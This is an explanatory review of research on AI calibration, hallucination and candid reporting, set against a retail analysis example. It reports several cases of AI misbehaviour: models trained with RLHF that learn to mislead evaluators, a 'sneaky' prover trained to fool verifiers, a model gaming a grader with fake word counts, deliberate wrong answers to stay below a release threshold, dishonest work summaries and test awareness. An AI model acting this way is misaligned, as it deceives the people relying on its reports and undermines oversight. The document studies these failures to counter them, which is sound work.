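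This explains why models make errors but not why they state them as facts. Kalai and colleagues blame that confidence on how developers grade models in the second stage. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

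The peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets over three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the model that misleads people more. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, so accuracy scores evidently aren't the only influence on how models are developed. The argument is convincing that accuracy scores reward guessing, but less convincing about how much of any model's overconfidence they caused.

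Training on people's preferences also encourages models to sound confident. Developers often train a language model using scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), drawing on earlier work, reports that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a study by Leng and colleagues in which reward models often favoured high-confidence replies, whether or not the replies were correct.

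Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared four families of small open models before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the probability the models gave their chosen answers and the share of those answers that were right grew by 9.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 10.1). The four families use related training recipes, so this is good evidence about them but only suggestive about other models.

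### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The model reads that it should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

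This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint prints it as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above two-thirds. The 2026 version has 3.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
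| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A model that is 70% confident that discounts raise retention would lose 0.2 points on average by writing "Discounts raise retention", so it should say that it doesn't know. The right confidence threshold depends on what the answer is for. In the earlier example of 100 discount schemes, a failure cost twice what a success earned, so the matching penalty is 2 and the threshold is two-thirds. Since 70% is just above that threshold, the model should make the claim.

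Several national exams use penalties of this kind, or used to, and AI researchers have used them in specialised tests of false answers. Kalai and colleagues want them in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, with the threshold shown to the model. If the threshold is hidden, either a model that often declines to answer or one that usually guesses can score higher, depending on the penalty, and developers have no agreed way to choose between them.

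The 2026 paper tests this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It uses an equivalent scoring rule: a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstention earns $t$. All four models abstained more as $t$ rose, but not enough. At the values of $t$ that correspond to penalties of 3 and 9, each model would have scored higher by never answering.

The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer would have had a reason to reject it. Under the stated penalties, it raised every model's score. The paper also reports a gain with no penalty, but for a different method, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

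This scheme suits short factual questions better than business reports. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" leave out hedges, partial answers and errors of different sizes. A report on 1,200 customers might contain thirty claims, and a manager would not want the model to withhold the whole report because it was unsure of two of them.

### Whether models follow the threshold

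If a model abstains more often when its prompt states a penalty, it may be comparing its confidence with the threshold, or it may just be responding to the mention of abstaining. Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points.

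The models therefore did abstain, but the threshold's value had almost no effect on when they did. Without the extra line, raising the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. Some models answered a question at a high threshold after declining it at a lower one, which is inconsistent with following the rule with fixed beliefs. In the worst case, this inconsistency affected 40% of a model's questions.

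Moon also tested the models without requiring them to judge their own confidence. The prompt included a candidate answer, the probability that it was right, and the threshold, and the models had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. A model that followed the thresholds loosely would also score well below 1, though probably not that low. So these models would not have followed the rule even if they had judged their own confidence perfectly.

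Larger models do better, but the wording of the request matters for them too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that the researchers used to make GPT-4o abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 other prompts, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%.

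Training one model to follow any threshold has proved difficult. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on correct decisions at two thresholds, but it did not follow other thresholds consistently, and it stopped abstaining when one line was added to the prompt. A version trained at four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose but still failed the test Moon had set in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) discusses an earlier attempt that put a different target in each training prompt and used Kalai and colleagues' penalty in the reward. The researchers attributed its failure to the wide range of targets, which made it hard for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

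A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon took each model's probability that its own answer was true, corrected it using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers above the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore never lets more answers through. But the correction has to suit the questions. When Moon computed the correction on one trivia set and applied it to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than telling the models they could abstain.

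### Rewarding an accurate percentage

If a model states a good probability, the reader can apply her own threshold. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. They use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to someone who states the true probability. Weather forecasters have long used one such rule, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

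The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$. Its reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared error of $q$:

$$R = z-(q-z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$E[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, its expected score is 0.6² = 0.36. If it states 100%, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, so its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, its expected score would be 0.60 whatever confidence it stated.

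A model that states its true chance $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so it also has a reason to give the answer most likely to be right. With the squared error alone, it could get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other proper scoring rules still favor doing this even when the model also earns a point for being right. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns zero. With the squared error, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.09, and the deliberately wrong one still earns zero.

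This reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. The same answer can be scored at every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above $t$, its average score across thresholds is exactly $(1+R)/2$, where $R$ is Damani and colleagues' reward. Training on that reward therefore prepares a model for all thresholds at once, without the model having to apply one itself.

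Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions lacked both paragraphs needed for the answer, and another third lacked one of them. The researchers then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics. A lower ECE means better calibration, and a higher AUC means better discrimination.

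| Training | Right, similar questions | ECE | AUC | Right, other questions | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model to rate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

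On questions like those in training, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model may have learned partly to notice when paragraphs were missing. That skill is useful and close to what the retail report lacked, but it is narrower than a general ability to recognize what it doesn't know.

The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. The trained model's ECE there was 0.21, about half the base model's, but its stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. A manager who needs to know whether a claim is more or less than two-thirds likely to be true could not rely on it. Damani and colleagues say the error on unfamiliar tasks is often high, and their model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

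When the training used mathematics instead, the reward cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The second model, which only rated confidence, did just as well on ECE and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. Running two models costs more, but a firm that mainly wants to find wrong answers might think it worth the money.

The researchers also tested whether the benefit came from the reward or from having the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before giving a number. When the model trained only for right answers wrote such an analysis, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the new reward reached 0.09 without any analysis. Asking a model to analyze its uncertainty seems to do little unless its training rewards reporting that uncertainty accurately.

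### Why reasoning models keep giving high numbers

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that this training has a weakness in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They asked three such models, including Qwen3-8B, how confident they were in their answers to mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated confidence below 50%, and the models also stated high confidence in wrong answers.

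Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 98 of 100 attempts and 60% in the other two. The 60% attempts score better, but there are too few of them to affect the training much. In the simplified version of this training that Wang and colleagues analyse, the push towards any figure is proportional to how often the model already states it. The push towards 60% would be about 13 times as strong if the model stated the two figures equally often.

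Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward and compared its results on two sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had learned to lower its confidence overall without learning much about which problems were hard. Wang and colleagues also report that discrimination didn't improve during training, but this is hard to reconcile with their final results, in which AUC on mathematics rose from 0.72 to 0.82.

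Their remedy is a preparatory stage that trains the model to state a wide range of confidence levels. They have the model answer each question 50 times and give every answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. Across all 50 answers, the targets average 60%, which is the model's success rate on the question. The model then trains on a sample with equal numbers of answers at each target. It practises stating low confidence on wrong answers, but learns to copy the reasoning only from right ones. Reinforcement learning follows as before.

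| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Preparatory stage, then the same reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Accuracy also rose slightly with the preparatory stage. The stage improved average ECE and AUC for all four other confidence-training methods that Wang and colleagues tried, so the result probably doesn't depend on the details of one reward. The third row also provides independent support for Damani and colleagues' method. Their reward improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks in a different model, although the remaining error was larger than in their own tests.

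On unfamiliar tasks, even the best of these models was off by about 17 to 18 points. These models are all small, and the laboratories that make the largest models may have trained them in similar ways without publishing the details. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions matters a lot for the retailer because nobody has a large set of past discount reports with known answers to train on.

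Training a model to state its confidence in words also seems to work less well than training it to use numbers. When the model gave percentages, the preparatory stage reduced ECE on other tasks from 0.328 to 0.182. When it had to choose "low", "medium" or "high", which can't match the true probability as closely, the reduction was from 0.241 to 0.203.

### Matching hedges to the model's own doubt

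Rewards for calibration need a supply of questions with known answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, avoid this by training for faithfulness, which means that the wording matches the model's own confidence whether or not that confidence is justified. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question ten times.
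2. For each answer, a program works out the share of the other answers that don't contradict it. This serves as the model's confidence.
3. A table converts the share into a phrase based on how people usually interpret it. For example, 0.55 to 0.70 becomes "likely" and 0.80 to 0.90 becomes "very likely".
4. Another model works the phrase into the answer.
5. The original model trains on the hedged answers.

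After training, the model can add a suitable hedge without answering ten times. The researchers measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means wording and confidence always match and 0.5 means they are unrelated. OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 on factual questions before training. Asking it to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58, while training raised it to 0.78. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, but accuracy fell by up to 3.6 points.

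A model's stated confidence can faithfully reflect how consistent its answers are and still mislead readers. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, it would be faithful for it to say it is "certain". Eikema and colleagues accept this limitation and leave correcting such errors to other kinds of training.

The wording can also confuse people in a way the faithfulness score doesn't detect. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Elsley was its best guess, with a confidence of 20% to 30%, but most people would take the sentence as evidence that somebody else directed the film. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but there is only about one chance in four that I'm right" would convey the same confidence without suggesting that the model had ruled him out. The model called its own answer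 "impossible" or "almost impossible" in about 54% of its responses on the main test.

GPT-5 rated how decisive the answers sounded, and its ratings closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 100. But both used the same table of phrases, and neither set of ratings measures what an ordinary reader would have believed after reading the sentence about Elsley.

Eikema and colleagues tested short factual answers from models that don't write long reasoning first. Reasoning could make a model's confidence harder to measure. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the token probabilities of the final answer were much too high (ECE 0.36), because the model had usually settled on an answer in its reasoning and was then copying it out. Comparing repeated answers avoids that problem, but each answer requires a new chain of reasoning, and a long business report would also have to be split into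 separate claims.

### Putting a reader in the training loop

Two methods from 2024 train on a reader's response instead of on the model's wording. In LACIE, by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, a second model plays a listener who accepts or rejects each answer. Training favors right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that the listener rejects. The first model can therefore learn about any feature of the text that makes a listener more confident, including tone and detail, without anyone listing those features in advance.

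In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band and colleagues (2024) work with longer texts that contain several claims. A reader uses the text to give probabilities for the answers to related questions, and the training rewards text that leads to good forecasts. This method is the closest to the retail manager's situation. If she had to forecast whether discounts would work in another region, she would forecast less well from a report that omitted which region its data came from. In principle, then, the reward could teach a model to state the scope of its claims as well as its confidence in them.

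Asking a listener to accept or reject an answer tests a model's stated confidence less finely than asking for a forecast. In a simplified version of LACIE, the listener accepts answers that sound sure and rejects those that sound doubtful. The model earns a point when that choice is correct and loses one when it is wrong. An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average if it sounds sure and −0.2 if it sounds doubtful. The model scores best by sounding as sure at 60% as it does at 95%, so a reader can't tell the two apart. A reward based on forecasts gives the model a reason to distinguish them.

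Either way, the training depends on who the listener is. Suppose the listener also rejects a sure-sounding answer if it spots an error. A specialist spots 60% of errors and a novice 15%, as in the previous section's example, and neither rejects a right answer that sounds sure. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

| Listener used in training | Answer sounds sure | Answer sounds doubtful | What the model learns |
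|---|---|---|---|
| Spots 60% of errors | 0.52 | 0.20 | To sound sure |
| Spots 15% of errors | −0.02 | 0.20 | To sound doubtful |

When a model is trained with the specialist, its confident answers do little harm because she catches most of its mistakes. If novices then use that model, 60 of every 100 such answers will be wrong, and they will accept 51 of those 60. Training with the novice avoids this, but the model will then sound doubtful about answers that a specialist could have checked and used. In both cases the model is calibrated by the standard it trained on, but its wording suits the reader it trained with, who may differ from the reader who uses it.

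Forecasts don't remove this problem. Suppose a claim is 70% likely to be right, and the simulated listener takes the model's wording to mean 70%. A manager takes the same wording to mean 85%, and an analyst takes it to mean 55%. For readers with forecasts $r_i$ and an average of $\bar r$, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-p)^2=(\bar r-p)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here the average forecast is exactly right, so the first term is zero, but each reader's forecast is off by 15 points. Training with a single simulated listener doesn't push the model to reduce the second term, because one forecast can't show disagreement between readers. More cautious wording would improve the manager's forecast but worsen the analyst's.

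Real readers probably differ enough to matter. Psychologists and laypeople in Peters and colleagues' study interpreted the same sentences differently, and people disagree widely about what "possible" means. Developers could train with a mixture of simulated readers, or tell the model who will read the report. Eikema and colleagues suggest matching hedges to how each user understands them. Like stating a percentage, this would address differences in interpretation, but it wouldn't help a reader who lacks the knowledge to notice an error.

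Damani, Wang, Eikema and their colleagues all judged their models by answer keys or other models' ratings, so their results are about expressed confidence, not what people believe. Both teams that trained with a listener also ran tests with people, but good results with one group of readers would not show that the same text works for another. To find out, researchers would have to give the same trained output to laypeople and specialists and record how many right and wrong answers each group accepted.

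## Training models to report their work candidly and checkably

Even with an accurate percentage, the retail manager would not know that the model never checked whether the discounts had gone to the most loyal customers. She needs the model to report what it left undone and to present the work it did so that someone can check it. Developers can train models to do both, but much of their existing training rewards a model when people approve of its output, even if the output is wrong.

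### When approval is the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences, so it doesn't penalize errors that the people judging the output don't notice. Suppose the manager compares two drafts that both say discounts raise retention, but only one adds that loyal customers may have received most of the discounts. If she and other raters prefer the draft without this warning because it is clearer, the model learns to leave the warning out, even though nobody wanted it to hide anything.

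*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes people worse at judging a model's work. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a hard problem, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

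The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of similar answers, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

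| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last column is the over-reliance rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward, people were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. If accuracy did not change at all, the first two columns of figures imply that about a third of the extra mistakes in that row came from rejecting right answers. The answers had become harder to judge as well as more persuasive. In the other two rows, nearly all the extra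 mistakes came from accepting wrong outputs.

People put at least as much effort into checking the model's work after training as before. They used their full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The outputs, however, had changed. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which was easy to spot. Afterwards, its wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became more complicated, so the students relied on tests instead of following the logic. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test that a student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's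 tests but often failed the first test a student tried.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. When those models were wrong, they misled people far less often, so the problem came from the original reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on programs from the models trained with the original reward.

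The models were small (about 7 billion parameters), and the time limits were short. The programming result is also less surprising than the others, because training explicitly rewarded the model for passing easy tests. It is still informative, because the model's skill at passing easy tests carried over to the students' tests, which were new to it. The researchers did not vary how capable the evaluators were, so a specialist given an afternoon might have done much better.

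### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Training a model only to get correct answers can make its work hard for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use "legibility" to mean how easily a reader can check a solution. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training. Although this reward does not encourage a model to make wrong answers persuasive, it does not encourage it to explain correct ones either.

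Their remedy uses two models. A large "prover" writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" scores how likely each one is to be right. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier studies solutions with known answers and learns to score right ones above wrong ones.
2. The prover trains against that verifier. Its instructions tell it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", with equal probability.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting points and begin again.

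The prover's reward depends on its role. If $s$ is the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeds the average for that problem and role, the rewards are:

| Solution | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| Right, above-average score | $+s$ | $-s$ |
| Wrong, above-average score | $-s$ | $+s$ |
| Right or wrong, average score or below | $-1$ | $-1$ |

A helpful prover therefore loses a point for a right answer that the verifier rates as unconvincing. The sneaky prover supplies convincing wrong solutions for the verifier to train on. Without them, the verifier could stay easy to fool, and the helpful prover would learn to get high ratings from it, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to get high ratings from people.

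Kirchner and colleagues define the ideal result by two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always right and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. For a human checker, a failure of completeness could show up as under-reliance, and a failure of soundness would be over-reliance. The researchers prove that, for idealised provers, the game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold. Real models meet neither condition perfectly, so the evidence has to come from the experiment.

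The helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds but remained below that of the model trained only for right answers. The researchers call this gap a "legibility tax". They also had people judge the solutions, again with 45 seconds for each. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly over the rounds. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, and the helpful prover got many more problems right than the original model. The method therefore kept solutions checkable while accuracy improved, but there is no sign that it made them easier to check than at the start.

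The loss of accuracy from legibility training in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment might be avoidable. They suggest letting one model solve the problem without having to make its work legible, and training another to turn the result into a clear justification.

The verifier's size mattered too. In the main experiment, it had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. A verifier ten times smaller made the training unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. The researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause in either case, but the second result fits the idea that a model learns to write for the reader it trains with.

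The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have only one subtle flaw, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. People became worse at spotting these flaws, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws of its own. Sneaky solutions could be useful for training reviewers. But both provers are the same model with different instructions, so a company that released that model would be releasing one trained to deceive checkers. The company could avoid this by releasing only a separate model trained on the helpful prover's solutions.

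All of this work used one set of school mathematics problems, which have known answers and can be solved with every step written out. The retailer has no answer key for its discount report. If the report doesn't mention how loyal the customers were beforehand, a verifier that sees only the text has no faulty step to find.

### A second report, rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method meant to reveal what a model leaves out. After answering, the model receives a further instruction to write a "confession", a separate report on how well the answer followed its instructions. The model must list everything the answer should have done, including implicit requirements, judge whether the answer met each one, and describe any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. For the retail report, the model might state that it had to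 examine 12 monthly files, opened nine, and assumed without checking that the two groups of customers were similar.

A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. Ordinary training has no separate reward for the admission, and admitting to cheating in the main answer could lower the model's score.

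The scoring model can be fooled, so a dishonest confession might also earn a reward. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty will usually be easier. They imagine a programming task so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a cheat fools the grader 50% of the time, so the model earns more reward by cheating. If the model then denies cheating, the denial might also fool the grader half the time. But if it confesses, it can point to the exact line of code that cheats, which is easy to verify. As long as the grader accepts more than half of such admissions, confessing earns more reward on average than lying.

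The argument is convincing for misconduct that leaves traces. It is weaker when the grader can't tell that anything went wrong, because a false "I complied with every instruction" may earn as much reward as an admission. For example, checking that nothing is missing from a long analysis can be almost as hard as checking the analysis itself. In such cases the reward does little to favour honesty, unless the model has already learned to be honest in cases that are easier to verify.

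OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a deliberately weak grader. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences regardless of their real length. As training went on, the weak grader scored the answers higher while a stronger one scored them lower, much as happened with Wen and colleagues' human evaluators. The same weak grader scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. This is good evidence that confessions can become more accurate even with a poor grader. But the failures were easy to verify once the model had pointed them out, so the method should do well on this kind of task.

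For its main results, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as breaking instructions or inventing facts. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. How much higher depends on how often the model misbehaved. The table shows two hypothetical examples for 1,000 answers, assuming the model never confesses to something it did not do.

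| Answers that broke an instruction | Broke one and did not confess | Share of failures missed | Share compliant when nothing is confessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 44% | 95% |
| 500 | 44 | 9% | 92% |

In the first case, 90% of the answers were compliant, so a clean confession should raise a reader's estimate that an answer is compliant only from 90% to 95%. In the second case, the estimate should rise from 50% to 92%. Readers therefore can't tell from the 4.4% figure alone how much a clean confession adds.

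In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the model rarely falsely accused itself even before training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to say plainly that it had failed instead of saying that it wasn't sure. An apparent exception was a test of whether the model would answer badly on purpose after being told that OpenAI would not release a model scoring above 50%. In borderline cases, the trained model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

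Most missed failures went unreported because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is a serious limit for the retail manager, because a confession could reveal that the model decided to skip the comparison of loyalty, but not that the comparison never occurred to it. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed format has a related problem, because a model may answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem nobody knew to ask about. They see the model's written reasoning as complementary, since it can reveal problems that nobody anticipated.

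A confession also doesn't change the answer. OpenAI describes confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, and reports that a model's confession sometimes discloses things concealed in its main answer. If an analyst requests the confession but forwards only the report, the manager still reads "Discounts raise retention". OpenAI also calls the work a proof of concept that used relatively little computing power and data for training.

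### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes how the company wants its general-access Claude models to behave, and the company uses it directly in training them. It asks for "high standards of honesty" and treats honesty as part of being "broadly ethical", which generally takes priority over being helpful if the two conflict. But it also rejects help that is "watered-down" or hedges everything. In the retail report, one clear sentence about loyal customers would fit this guidance better than ten general warnings about AI.

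This balance is hard to write as a rule. Anthropic says it generally prefers to train judgement, because training a narrow behaviour can have broad effects. For example, a rule to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A rule that every analysis must end with a list of limitations could plausibly go wrong in the same way. The model might learn to list everything that could excuse an error, which would make the important limitation hard to find. But judgement is harder for outsiders to test than a rule, as Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution.

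OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. It includes default behaviours for honesty and factuality, and OpenAI has built tests to measure how well models follow it, according to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). An early version, quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, listed "Express uncertainty" as a default, and also asked models to be thorough but efficient and to respect length limits. These aims conflict because every caveat makes a report longer, so a model has to decide which caveats the reader most needs.

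Both companies treat these documents as unfinished and revise them. A written norm is evidence of what a developer wants, but Anthropic warns in its document that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

### Measuring dishonest summaries

Developers report some of their own measurements in the system cards they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, includes a test of "code summary honesty". It also includes tests of whether the model reports flawed results uncritically, investigates lazily or is overconfident.

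According to Digital Applied (2026), a secondary account of the card, the test asks a model to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. It gives these rates of dishonest summaries:

| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

If these figures are accurate, the improvement is large, and it came before Fable 5, since the older Opus 4.8 did slightly better. How much it helps a reader depends on how often work is unfinished. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 coding sessions, 200 of them end with something missing, and every dishonest summary presents the work as complete. At Sonnet 4.6's rate, 930 summaries would present the work as complete, and 130 of those (14%) would be wrong. At Fable 5's rate, 9 of 809 such summaries (about 1%) would be wrong.

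A developer would usually be right to rely on the second set of summaries, but might check the nine false ones less carefully. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people often gave up a correct answer when an adviser with a perfect record contradicted it. A lower rate of false reports will usually still be better overall, because people receive far fewer of them.

The comparison can't show which training method helped, because Anthropic's three models may differ in size, data and many stages of training. It also can't show that confessions or prover-verifier training would produce the same improvement, since OpenAI researchers developed those methods on other models. The rate depends on what counts as dishonest. A summary that omits a failing test and one that claims the test passed both mislead the reader, but a grader using a narrow definition might count only the false claim.

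These tests are also Anthropic's own, and the company has an obvious interest in good results, though it publishes unflattering ones too. The same system card lists a case in which Claude claimed to have tested work end to end when it had not, and another in which it reported a security problem based on a test it never ran. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 showed significant signs of recognising when it was being tested and of reasoning about being graded, not all of which appeared in its written reasoning. A model that recognises an honesty test might summarise its work more candidly there than it does for a customer. Tests built from ordinary sessions and run by people outside the company would be better evidence.

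A model's summaries can also be candid even when its work is hard to check. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning text was somewhat denser and had more jargon than that of earlier models. Something similar happened to Kirchner and colleagues' model when they rewarded it only for right answers, though the cause may be different. Developers would find it harder to use such reasoning to confirm a summary that looks honest.

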